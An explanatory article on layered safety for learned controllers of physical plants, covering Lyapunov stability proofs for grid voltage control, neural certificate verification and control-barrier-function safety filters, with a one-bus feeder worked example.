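# Layered safety for learned controllers: stable policies, real-time safety filters and filter tuning

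## What makes a learned controller safe, and why use several layers?

A controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, repeatedly measures a physical system and sends it commands. Engineers traditionally write a controller's rule by hand, starting from equations for the system. A learned controller gets its rule from data, and the rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The network can perform better than a hand-written rule and still drive a machine or a power grid into a dangerous state when conditions differ from those in its training. Layered safety surrounds a learned controller with several protections that work at different speeds, so that one can catch problems that another misses.

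Control engineers call the physical system, such as a robot, an aircraft or a power line, the plant. The state is the set of numbers that describe the plant at one moment, such as a car's position, speed and heading. The policy is the rule that turns the state into a command. Each round of measuring, computing and acting is one control step, which may last a few milliseconds on a robot or a second on a power line.

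Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries a command, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts the network to collect more reward over time. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this trial and error includes trying unsafe commands, and that the conventional method has no effective way to rule them out. A designer can subtract reward for every violation, but the policy can still learn to commit violations if the reward it collects elsewhere outweighs the penalty.

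In *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to control voltage on two simulated local power networks. They then tested each trained controller on 500 cases in which the voltage had strayed out of its permitted band. The controller failed to bring the voltage back in about 4% of cases on a network with 13 buses (connection points in the grid), and in about 63% on a network with 123 buses. On the small network, it needed 2.3 steps on average when it succeeded, against 4.5 for a policy that the same researchers had designed to be stable, which recovered in every case. The speed comparison is biased toward the standard algorithm because the 2.3 average excludes its failures, and judging by successful runs alone would mean choosing the less reliable controller.

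### Settling down and staying within limits

The failures in that experiment were failures of stability. A plant is stable if it stays near a desired state, and a stronger form of stability also requires it to return there after a disturbance. Respecting limits is a different property, which requires that a given quantity never cross a set bound, whatever the plant does in the long run.

*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) uses an oven to illustrate the difference between safety and stability. Safety requires that the temperature never reach 400 °F, because more heat would damage the components. Stability requires that it settle at 200 °F. A controller that lets the oven heat to 420 °F before it settles at 200 °F is stable but unsafe, because the components are ruined along the way. A controller that holds the oven at 350 °F forever is safe but never brings it to 200 °F.

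So neither stability nor safety implies the other, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) also stress in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), however, calls stability a necessary condition for safety. This is reasonable for a vehicle that has to follow a path, since it will eventually hit something if its swings keep growing, but the oven at 350 °F shows that it does not hold in general. The same paper also gives an example of stability without safety, in which a robot follows its path stably but hits an obstacle on one of its swings.

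Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction loses energy until it rests at the bottom, and we can know this without working out its path. Similarly, a Lyapunov function is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and decreases steadily as the plant moves. Engineers call such a function a certificate because checking its properties proves something about every possible run.

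A Lyapunov function can also show that a plant stays within its limits. Its value never rises, so the plant can never leave the region where the value is at or below its starting level. If that region contains no forbidden state, the plant is safe as well as stable. A ball that starts low enough in the bowl never reaches the rim. The first oven lacks this guarantee because its region includes temperatures above 400 °F.

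### The car that can no longer stop

A system that respects its limits now may still be unable to respect them later. The constraint set contains the states that respect the stated limits at this moment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is unsafe because it cannot stop in time.

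A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 100 miles per hour, about 45 metres per second, with strong braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs roughly 125 metres. If the car is 100 metres from the wall and cannot steer around it, a crash is already certain, even though the car is still on a clear road.

The safe set contains the states from which some permitted sequence of commands keeps the system within its limits forever. For this car, it is every combination of speed and distance in which the distance is at least v²/(2a). The set depends on the brakes as well as the wall, so with half the braking power the car needs 250 metres. For robots, the boundary is harder to find. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) lists speed, orientation, motor limits, sensor range and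 obstacle movement among the factors that affect whether a robot can still avoid a collision. A monitor that tests only the constraint set would raise its alarm too late to prevent a violation.

It is hard to find a safe set large enough for the plant to do useful work inside it, though finding some safe set is easy. For example, a robot in an empty room can avoid collisions forever by standing still, but Hsu and colleagues note that such a robot would not satisfy some customers.

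### One bus on a feeder

The later arguments use the example of a feeder, a power line that runs from a substation to the customers of a district. Solar panels raise the voltage along the feeder at midday, and heavy demand lowers it in the evening. In its guidance *Proper Service Voltage Ranges*, the American utility Idaho Power aims to keep the voltage within 5% of its nominal value, so a 480-volt service should stay between 456 and 504 volts.

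The inverters that connect solar panels to the line can correct the voltage by injecting or absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing net work. In the model that Feng and colleagues use, the voltage is the sum of two parts: one proportional to the reactive power, and one that depends on sunshine and demand. The command u sets how fast the reactive power changes. As long as sunshine and demand hold steady, each control step therefore shifts the voltage by an amount proportional to u. For a single bus, sampled every second, with e for the deviation from the target as a fraction of the nominal voltage, this gives

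e(t+1) = e(t) + x·u(t), with x = 0.2 and limits −0.05 ≤ e ≤ 0.05.

If the voltage is 3% high, e is 0.03. A command of −0.1 changes e by 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so a second later e is 0.01.

This is a teaching model, and the value of x is chosen to make the arithmetic easy rather than to match a particular line. A real feeder has many buses that affect one another, its equations are nonlinear, and its inverters have a maximum output. The model also has no momentum, so a command of zero leaves e unchanged. Every state within the limits is therefore safe, which means the constraint set and the safe set are the same.

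A bus can face the same problem as the car if its inverter is weak and there is a disturbance. Suppose the inverter can lower e by at most 0.01 per second, and sunlight returning after a cloud raises it by 0.02 per second for three seconds. A bus at 0.03 when the sun comes out is well within its limits, but it will end at 0.06 or higher, which is outside them. Only a bus that starts at 0.02 or below can stay within its limits.

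### Limits on the average and limits that must hold every time

The feeder's limits can mean different things, and the designer's choice of meaning matters a great deal. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety requirement into a learning problem. The most popular puts a ceiling on the expected total cost of a run. One of the strictest requires the cost to stay under its threshold at every step, with probability 1.

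Suppose a controller incurs a cost of 1 for every second that the voltage is outside its band, and its average cost per second may not exceed 0.001. The voltage can then be outside the band for about 86 of the 86,400 seconds in a day, scattered or all in one stretch. Because the limit applies only to the average, a day with no violations allows twice as many seconds of violation the next day. Designers like this kind of limit because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so the algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward.

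*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference with a toy problem. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage; going right ends both. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, in every run. If damage must only average 5 or less, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. This policy averages exactly 5 units of damage, but one run in six does none and about one in three does more than 5.

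A strict enough limit on an average can also control rare failures. If the expected number of unsafe steps per run stays below a small number δ, the probability of a run with any unsafe step cannot exceed δ, because each such run contains at least one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this limit into training by subtracting an equal share of δ at each step. For a run of 100 steps and δ = 0.01, an unsafe step adds 0.9999 to the total and a safe one subtracts 0.0001. This δ still permits one failing run in a hundred. The bound is exact when late steps count as much as early ones, and slightly loose when later steps are discounted, as is usual.

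Whether that is acceptable depends on the plant. Hsu and colleagues would accept rare failures from a robot vacuum cleaner but not from a self-driving car, where they can be fatal. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that too much torque can wreck in a single step. In power grids, some voltage and line limits can be exceeded briefly, according to Su and colleagues, but most constraints must hold at every instant. Idaho Power promises only to "strive" for its 5% band, and only under normal operating conditions. The worked example uses hard limits because the protections must be able to enforce them.

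Even a hard guarantee holds only for the disturbances the designer allowed for, and only if the plant behaves like the model. Su and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy every constraint in theory and break one on the real grid, because simulations differ from real systems. This is the main reason for using more than one layer.

### Three layers, three clocks

The first layer is a proof, completed before release, that the policy will bring the plant back to its desired state. Engineers usually prove this with a Lyapunov function. They want a proof because testing can't cover enough hours to show that failures are rare enough. Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flying.

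The second layer, the safety filter, sits between the policy and the plant. At every control step, it checks the command that the policy proposes (the nominal command), passes it on if it is safe and changes it if it is not. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, a safety certificate that turns the remaining margin to a limit into a condition on the command.

The third layer, filter tuning, works over many steps, perhaps minutes or hours. It compares what the filter predicted with what the plant did and adjusts the filter's settings.

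The feeder example shows why a filter cannot replace the stability proof. Under the policy u = −11e, the voltage deviation e changes sign and grows by a fifth at each step, so a deviation of 0.01 becomes −0.012, then 0.0144. The first eight commands keep the voltage within its limits, so a filter that checks only the next step passes them all. The ninth would take e to about −0.052, and the filter cuts it back to −0.05. After that, every command would exceed a limit without the filter, which trims each one, and e alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 every second indefinitely. Customers would find these swings unacceptable even though the voltage stays within its limits, and the stability proof is meant to reject such a policy before it is installed.

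The policy u = −9e is stable because each deviation changes sign and shrinks by a fifth. Suppose the operator raises the lower limit from −0.05 to −0.03 to protect a sensitive customer. From a deviation of 0.05, the policy's next command takes the voltage to −0.04, which is below the new limit. The stability proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the voltage stays within that limit. A filter with the new limit would change the command from −0.45 to −0.40, and the voltage would stop at −0.03. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a proof rests on assumptions fixed at design time, and nobody can list in advance every condition that a plant will meet.

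The best-known rescue by a filter involved a human pilot. In May 2016, Hobbs and colleagues recount, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system performed this manoeuvre with a backup controller, a simple, trusted controller that can bring the plant to a safe state. Its response does not depend on why the commands are bad, or on whether a person or a neural network is giving them. Engineers can therefore replace the policy without verifying the filter again, which Hobbs and colleagues consider the great practical advantage of such filters. They add that engineers still need some confidence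 in the policy.

The filter does need a decent model of the plant. Suppose the utility reroutes the line and the true gain rises from 0.2 to 0.3. At e = 0.04, the filter still passes a command of 0.05 because it calculates that e will end exactly at the limit of 0.05, but e ends at 0.055. The filter will repeat this error whenever a command would bring e close to the limit, and the stability proof cannot correct it because it was completed before the gain changed. Only a process that records predictions and compares them with outcomes can find the error and enlarge the filter's margin. The same process can also reduce the margin if the filter has been too cautious.

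Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, built a filter of this kind. It switches from the nominal policy to a learned safe one when the nominal command might be unsafe, and it adjusts the switching point based on its past errors. In two simulated tasks, it had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed switching point, especially in situations unlike the training data. Its guarantee is soft because any tuning that learns from mistakes needs some of them to happen first. *Neural Barriers* (2026) addresses the time that learning takes. Its controller issues commands at high frequency while separate modules learn the model's errors and estimate the uncertainty in what they have learned, so the plant never waits for learning to finish.

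Some direct evidence suggests that protections acting at different speeds work better together. *Layered Safety* (2026) combined a planner that looks ahead with a filter that acts in real time, and tested the pair on four-legged and humanoid robots. The combination gave a better trade-off between performance and robustness than either part alone. Those two parts differ from the three layers described here, so the result supports layering in general more than this particular stack. Extra layers also help little when they all rest on the same mistake, such as a wrong value of x, which can undermine both the stability proof and the filter.

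## How can a learned policy be proved stable?

A stability proof has to cover every state and disturbance within its assumptions. Engineers can prove a neural network policy stable in two ways. They can restrict the network so that every policy it can express is stable, which works when the plant's equations have a convenient structure, as in voltage control. Otherwise, as with most robots, they can train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function and use a program to check it throughout a region of states.

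### The grid model

Feng and colleagues begin with the standard power-flow equations for a radial feeder, one whose lines branch out from the substation without forming loops. They drop the terms for power lost in the lines, which leaves a linear model:

v = Xq + v_env

Here v lists the squared voltage at each bus, q lists the reactive power that the inverters inject, and v_env is the part of v that depends on sunshine and demand. The matrix X describes how reactive power at one bus changes the voltage at another. Its entry for two buses is twice the reactance (a line's opposition to changes in alternating current) of the line they share on the way to the substation. Two buses at the end of the same long line therefore affect each other strongly, while buses whose branches separate at the substation have no effect on each other because they share no line.

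If every line has positive reactance, X is positive definite, meaning that zᵀXz is positive for every nonzero list of numbers z. When the inverters change their reactive power by z, the voltages change by Xz, and the two changes point in broadly the same direction. This holds for any radial layout and any line lengths, so a policy can use this property without a detailed model of the feeder.

Each inverter measures only the voltage at its own bus. As on the one-bus feeder, its policy sets the rate at which its reactive power changes, over a control step of length ΔT:

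q(t+1) = q(t) + ΔT·u(v(t))

A simpler design would compute the reactive power directly from the latest voltage, for example q = −ke on the one-bus feeder. Suppose steady sunshine would raise the voltage by d. The voltage then settles only if 0.2k is below 1, and the remaining deviation is d/(1 + 0.2k), which is more than half of d. A disturbance of 0.12 would therefore leave a deviation above 0.06, outside the bus's limits, for any k that lets the voltage settle. A policy that sets the rate of change of reactive power avoids this, because the reactive power keeps building up until the deviation is gone.

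### How steep may the policy be?

On the one-bus feeder, the policy u = −ke gives

e(t+1) = (1 − 0.2k)·e(t).

With k = 4, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.2, so 0.04 becomes 0.008 and then 0.0016. With k = 12, the factor is −1.4, so 0.04 becomes −0.056 and then 0.078, and the voltage swings keep growing. The deviation dies out whenever the factor is strictly between −1 and 1, which happens for k between 0 and 10. This is why the policy with k = 11 failed earlier and the one with k = 9 passed.

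The limit of 10 on k assumes a one-second control step. The command is a rate, so its effect grows with the step length ΔT, and the general factor is 1 − 0.2kΔT. A longer step therefore lowers the limit on k. A policy with k = 12 settles if the inverter updates every half second, because the factor is then −0.2. A policy with k = 6 settles at one-second steps but diverges at two-second steps.

Feng and colleagues prove the same rule for a whole feeder. Their stability condition is

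−(2/ΔT)·X⁻¹ ≺ ∂u/∂v ≺ 0,

where ∂u/∂v is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each local policy, and A ≺ B means that B − A is positive definite. The right-hand side requires each inverter's command to fall as its voltage rises. The left-hand side limits how steeply it may fall, and for one bus it reduces to k < 10. Neighbours tighten this limit. Suppose two such buses share half of their line, so that X has 0.2 on its diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. When both voltages are high, each inverter lowers its neighbour's voltage as well as its own, and a slope that both use has to stay below about 6.7.

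The condition applies outside the permitted voltage band. The policy does nothing inside the band. Stability here means the voltages return to the band from any starting point.

The proof uses an unusual Lyapunov function. If v⁺ is the voltage one step later, the function is

V(v) = (v − v⁺)ᵀX⁻¹(v − v⁺),

so it measures how far the voltages are about to move, rather than how far they are from the target. For one bus that follows u = −ke, the next movement is 0.2ke, V equals 0.2k²e², and each step multiplies V by (1 − 0.2k)².

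For many buses, the next movement equals the present one multiplied by an average of the matrix G = I + ΔT·XD, where D = ∂u/∂v. V therefore falls if GᵀX⁻¹G − X⁻¹ is negative definite. This expression multiplies out to ΔT·(2D + ΔT·DXD), which is negative definite exactly when D lies between the two bounds. V stops falling only when nothing moves, which happens only when every controlled bus is inside its band. LaSalle's theorem, which extends Lyapunov's method to plants that come to rest somewhere in a set instead of at one point, then shows that the voltages of the controlled buses converge to their bands.

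The theorem does not bound how long recovery takes. The designer must restrict the slope to a narrower range to guarantee a particular rate of recovery. On the one-bus feeder, V at least halves at every step if the slope k lies between about 1.5 and 8.5.

### A network that can slope only one way

To satisfy the right-hand side of the condition, Feng and colleagues build each policy from a monotone network, one whose output can only rise as its input rises, and reverse its sign. The network adds up simple units called ReLUs, each of which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. If s is the excess of the voltage over its upper limit, the network computes

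g(s) = w₁·ReLU(s) + w₂·ReLU(s − c₂) + w₃·ReLU(s − c₃) + …

with breakpoints c₂, c₃ and so on in rising order. Past each breakpoint, the slope is the sum of all the weights up to that point, so g rises everywhere if every such partial sum is positive. For example, weights of 4, −2 and 3 give slopes of 4, then 2, then 5. A mirror image of the network handles voltages below the lower limit, and a three-phase feeder gets one network per phase.

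The learning algorithm does not change. It can choose any weights that satisfy the constraint, and with enough units the network can approximate any increasing function of one variable. Every policy the algorithm tries during training also has a slope of the required sign, so the protection applies during training too.

This design does not enforce the steepness limit. Feng and colleagues argue that real inverters sample thousands of times a second, which makes the limit too loose to matter much. Their experiments used one-second steps, and they checked the limit after training. On the 13-bus feeder, it held for any control frequency above 0.82 updates per second, so one update per second left a fairly thin margin. A designer could enforce the limit by capping the partial sums, at 10 for the one-bus feeder, but the cap depends on X, so limiting the policy's steepness requires a model of the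 feeder even though setting its direction does not.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang proved that strict monotonicity is also enough for stability in learned control of grid frequency, which drops when demand exceeds generation. Feng and colleagues took their network design from that work, but the two proofs need different Lyapunov functions.

### What the restriction costs

Feng and colleagues also ran the 500-case tests described earlier on three-phase versions of the two feeders. In every case, strong sun or heavy demand had pushed the starting voltages 5% to 15% away from nominal. They compared the monotone network with the standard algorithm's unrestricted network and with a linear policy whose slope they tuned with the same learning algorithm. The table gives the average number of steps to recover and the average reactive power used, in megavars (Mvar).

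| Feeder | Linear policy | Monotone network | Unrestricted network | Cases in which the unrestricted network failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 steps, 8.2 Mvar | 4.5 steps, 6.8 Mvar | 6.6 steps, 30.2 Mvar | 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 steps, 1,530 Mvar | 32.4 steps, 1,179 Mvar | 73.9 steps, 4,515 Mvar | 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 steps, 46.6 Mvar | 14.6 steps, 29.9 Mvar | 73.3 steps, 118 Mvar | 66% |
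| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 steps, 440 Mvar | 12.7 steps, 318 Mvar | 59.8 steps, 4,716 Mvar | 57% |

The monotone network recovered in every case. Feng and colleagues report that, compared with the linear policy, it reduced transient cost (the cost of the recovery itself) by an average of 26.7% and recovery time by an average of 23.6%. The saving in reactive power ranged from about 18% to 36%. A linear policy is also monotone but has only one adjustable slope, so the comparison shows how much a network's extra flexibility improves performance when stability is already assured.

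On the small single-phase feeder, they also tried model predictive control, which replans the next 30 steps before each command. Their planner was given the exact X and controlled all the inverters together, yet it needed slightly more steps than the network (4.55 against 4.47) and more reactive power. It planned with the linear model, whereas the network was trained on a simulator with the full nonlinear equations. The planner took 450 milliseconds per command, the linear policy 0.16 and the network 0.37, which is fast enough for about 2,000 commands a second.

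The guarantee covers only buses with a controller, which in the single-phase tests were 3 buses on the small feeder and 14 on the large one. Purely local control is also restrictive, because each inverter's policy must be monotone on its own. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) relaxes this requirement for buses that can exchange measurements. Only the joint policy of a group of such buses has to be monotone, so one inverter can react to another's voltage. The method builds this policy from the gradients of input-convex networks, because the output of such a network is a convex function of its input and the gradient of a convex function is always monotone.

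### Learning the Lyapunov function

A quadrotor or a robot arm has no counterpart to the matrix X. Its state includes speeds and angles, one motor affects several of them, and a push that reduces one error can increase another. No simple rule about the slope of the policy guarantees stability, so the designer has to look for a Lyapunov function for each plant. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) represents this function with a neural network. According to Feng and colleagues, the method penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions during training and verifies the conditions afterwards.

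A stability proof usually holds only in part of the state space. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) defines the region of attraction as the set of all starting states from which the plant converges to its target. To certify part of this region, a verifier checks that V falls throughout some box around the target. The proof then covers the largest set V ≤ c inside the box, because the plant cannot leave that set while V falls. A plant that starts in a corner of the box has no such guarantee, because it could leave the box while V is still falling.

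Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use a training loop typical of the field in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. Training from random starting values often fails, so they first train the policy to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller calculated from the plant's linearised equations. They then fit the Lyapunov network to this policy, and finally train both networks together, with a penalty wherever V does not fall from one step to the next.

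During joint training, a search routine looks for counterexamples by starting from random states and moving towards states where V falls least or even rises. The violations it finds are added to the training data. After a fixed amount of training, the verifier checks the entire region. Any violations it finds are also added to the data, and training resumes. On a pendulum, the best network design passed its first check in all five runs, while another design needed more than nine rounds on average.

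### How a program checks infinitely many states

A verifier bounds V over a whole cell of states at once. The one-bus feeder, for example, can have the policy u = −4e and V = e². In the cell from e = 0.03 to e = 0.05, the policy lowers e by between 0.024 and 0.04, so the next e lies between −0.01 and 0.026. The next V is therefore at most 0.000676, while the present V is at least 0.0009, so V falls at every state in the cell.

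The same calculation fails in the cell from 0.01 to 0.03. It allows the next V to be as large as 0.000484 and the present V to be as small as 0.0001, so it can't show that V falls. V does fall there, but the calculation treats e and the policy's correction to it as independent, when the correction is always exactly 0.8e. Splitting the cell solves the problem. The part from 0.02 to 0.03 passes at once, and the rest passes after one more split.

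Splitting takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into ten slices gives 100 cells for a plant with two variables and a million for one with six. Much of the progress in this field has come from tighter bounds, which reduce the number of splits needed.

A cell that touches the target never passes this calculation, however small, because the present V could be zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the target unchecked. They guarantee that the plant gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it exactly.

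The gap can also hide a serious mistake. A car that follows a circle has to keep its wheels turned even when it is exactly on the path. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which has language models write certificates and formal solvers check them, revisits a policy that Zhou and colleagues had verified for this task in 2022. At zero error, the policy gave the wrong steering command, so a car on the circle would leave it. The original check missed this because it skipped a disc of radius 0.1 around the target. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), Chang, Roohi and Gao's method has the same flaw, which makes its convergence guarantee unsound.

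Li and colleagues rule the mistake out with the formula for the policy:

u(x) = c·tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c))

Here N is the network, x* is the target state and u* is the command that holds the plant there. At the target, the two network terms cancel, so the command equals u* whatever the weights are. The command never exceeds the limit c because tanh stays between −1 and 1.

They also handle the area around the target more carefully, checking the band between two levels of V instead of skipping a box. An extra condition stops paths from escaping through the edge of the training box. This proves that every path starting in the outer set reaches the inner one in finite time and then stays there.

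### How large are the certified regions?

Li and colleagues obtain large regions mainly by choosing their training states well. On a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole), the region they eventually found filled less than 1% of the training box, so random samples would nearly all have missed it. Zubov's theorem describes a function that is zero at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, and they train the Lyapunov network towards this function. They train on states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and they enlarge the training box to include the farthest states that converging paths reach.

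When random samples replaced these, no cart-pole or quadrotor policy passed any check. With the original sampling but no counterexample stage, the policies passed every test that simulated sampled paths, but a search still found states, missed by the simulations, where V did not decrease.

For plants with more variables, some researchers instead prove contraction, which means that any two paths of the plant move closer together under a measure of distance called a contraction metric. If one is the desired path, the plant approaches it. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a policy and a contraction metric together for a quadrotor with ten state variables. They include the bounds in the training objective, so the region is already certified when training ends.

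The table lists the main results. The sizes are measured in products of units such as radians and metres per second, so they are not comparable between different plants.

| Work | Plant | State variables | What the check proved | Size of the region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum | 2 | Approach to the target | 821 | 259 s, including training |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Car on a circular path | 2 | Approach to the target | 56 | 73 s, including training |
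| Li and colleagues | Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Arrival in a small set around the target | 2,947 | 3.6 s |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Arrival in a small set around the target | 306 | 76,443 s (21 hours) |
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Paths never leave a set | Not reported | 209,504 s (58 hours) |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Paths converge while they stay in the region | Box with roll and pitch up to 22.5° | 644 s, including training |

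The cart-pole is the largest plant in the table with a full proof that it arrives near the target. The best earlier method that Li and colleagues tried on it certified a region of size 0.93 and succeeded in only one of five runs. dReal, a general-purpose solver used in much earlier work, returned no answer for the cart-pole. On the two-variable plants, it took between about two minutes and eleven hours, while the newer verifier took three or four seconds.

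For a quadrotor with six variables, Li and colleagues could prove only that it never leaves a certain set. For convergence, they relied on a search that found no counterexample. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve variables, even that search kept finding violations, and their evidence is that more than a million simulated paths all converged. Verification is harder for their method because it works in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound derivatives as well as the networks.

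The ten-variable result proves less than the number of variables suggests. Two paths are guaranteed to approach each other only while both paths and the shortest route between them stay inside the region, and the proof does not show that they stay there. In the simulations, some paths left the region before the policy brought them back. The proof also places no limit on the commands sent to the motors.

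A more elaborate network does not always certify a larger region. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's experiments on the car, a plain quadratic function certified a region that was on average 2.3 times as large as the best neural network's. On the pendulum, the best network's region was 2.5 times as large as the quadratic function's. Their pendulum is also easy to control, because its motor can exert about eight times the maximum torque from gravity.

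A designer may also want to keep a policy that already works. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts from the policy's value function, an estimate of future cost that many reinforcement learning algorithms already produce. The value function resembles a Lyapunov function but does not satisfy the stability conditions by itself, so the method adds a correction learned by a neural network and certifies the sum.

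### Where the proofs stop holding

Every proof in this section applies to a model of the plant. Feng and colleagues ignored line losses in the theory but included them in the simulations, where the monotone policy recovered in all 2,000 cases. These tests are good evidence, but they are not a proof. On the one-bus feeder, we can treat the losses as an error in the gain x, which the model sets at 0.2. The policy u = −4e remains stable for any gain below 0.5, while u = −9e fails once the gain exceeds 0.222. The gentler policy has a far larger margin and also converges faster, because it does not overshoot.

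A change in the grid's layout can cause a much larger error. When the rerouted line from the earlier example raises the gain to 0.3, the factor for a policy with k = 8 goes from −0.6 to −1.4, and the voltage diverges. The policy still slopes the right way, as the theorem requires on any radial feeder, but it is too steep for the new layout. The utility would have to recheck the steepness limit after every such change.

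Learned Lyapunov functions have the same problem, sometimes with an extra approximation. The stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which makes the proof easier for verification programs. Such a proof applies to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the network's error.

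Saturated inverters violate the voltage theorem's assumptions more directly, because the theorem requires the command to grow without limit as the deviation grows. On the one-bus feeder, limiting only the command slows the recovery, but limiting the total reactive power can prevent a full recovery. If q has to stay between −0.2 and 0.2, the inverter can shift the voltage by at most 0.04, so when sunshine raises the voltage by 0.10, no policy can bring the deviation below 0.06. The later work on communicating buses includes limits on reactive power. It leaves out explicit voltage limits because, without assumptions about sunshine and demand, it cannot guarantee that the voltage can always stay within its band.

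Li and colleagues' certificates do cover saturation, because the command limit is part of the policy that the verifier checks. However, this makes the region smaller. With a weak motor, their pendulum's region shrinks from 2,947 to 1,169.

A proof covers only the certified region, which may be much smaller than the set of states from which the policy works. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a policy that levitates an iron ball, and finds that V also decreases at states well outside the certified region. In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), a study of controllers that steer vehicles onto a path, the learned estimates covered 74% and 84% of the simulated region of attraction in two cases, but the formal check covered only an inner layer of each estimate. If a gust pushes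 a vehicle out of the certified region, the policy may still bring it back to the path, but the proof no longer guarantees this.

A stable feeder can still cross a limit on its way to the target. This can happen at the two buses that share half of their line, when their policies do nothing inside the band and have a slope of 4 outside it. Bus A starts at 0.10, far too high, and bus B starts at −0.05, just within its lower limit. The inverter at A issues a command of −4 × (0.10 − 0.05) = −0.2. This lowers A by 0.04, to 0.06, but it also lowers B by 0.02, to −0.07, which is outside its limit. Both voltages then return towards the band, as the theorem guarantees.

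The certificate for the car on the circular path has a similar weakness. Its Lyapunov function V combines the distance from the path with the error in heading, so V can fall while the distance grows. If there is a wall beside the road, the car may hit it during a manoeuvre that the certificate allows. A designer can prevent this by certifying only a set V ≤ c that lies within the limits, but the certified region is then smaller. This does not work on the feeder, because Feng and colleagues' function is zero throughout the permitted band, and every larger set V ≤ c includes voltages outside it. Keeping bus B within its limit would require correcting A's command at run time.

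## How does a real-time safety filter correct an unsafe command?

The command that corrected the voltage at bus A also lowered the voltage at bus B, pushing it out of its permitted band. A safety filter can prevent this by correcting the command before it reaches the plant. Filters differ mainly in how they determine what is safe. The simplest filter to run uses a control barrier function. Others plan ahead, compute the largest safe set in advance, or check that a backup controller could still take over.

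### How fast may the margin shrink?

On the one-bus feeder, the margin to the upper limit is h = 0.05 − e. It is nonnegative exactly when the voltage respects that limit. The filter accepts a command only if

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(t),

where γ is the barrier rate, a number above 0 and at most 1. Each step may therefore use up at most the fraction γ of the remaining margin. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state where it is nonnegative, some permitted command satisfies this condition.

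When e = 0.03, the margin is 0.02. A nominal command of 0.08 would raise e to 0.046 and leave a margin of 0.004. A barrier rate of 0.5 requires at least half the current margin, 0.01, to remain after the step, so e may rise only to 0.04 and the filter reduces the command to 0.05. A barrier rate of 1 allows one step to use the whole margin, so the filter accepts any command up to 0.1 and leaves 0.08 unchanged.

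Both settings keep the voltage within the limit. If the margin h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, because the condition keeps it at least (1 − γ)ᵗ times its starting value after t steps. If the policy keeps pushing the voltage up, γ = 0.5 lets the margin fall from 0.02 to 0.01 and then 0.005, but never to zero. The lower limit needs its own function, 0.05 + e, which at e = 0.03 and γ = 0.5 rules out commands below −0.2.

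Robots and aircraft usually have continuous-time models, in which the condition applies to ḣ, the rate at which h changes:

ḣ ≥ −α·h.

The barrier rate α now has units of "per second". The margin h can fall no faster than ḣ = −αh. Falling at exactly that rate gives the curve h(t) = h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero without crossing it. The true margin cannot drop below this curve, because wherever the two meet, the margin falls no faster than the curve.

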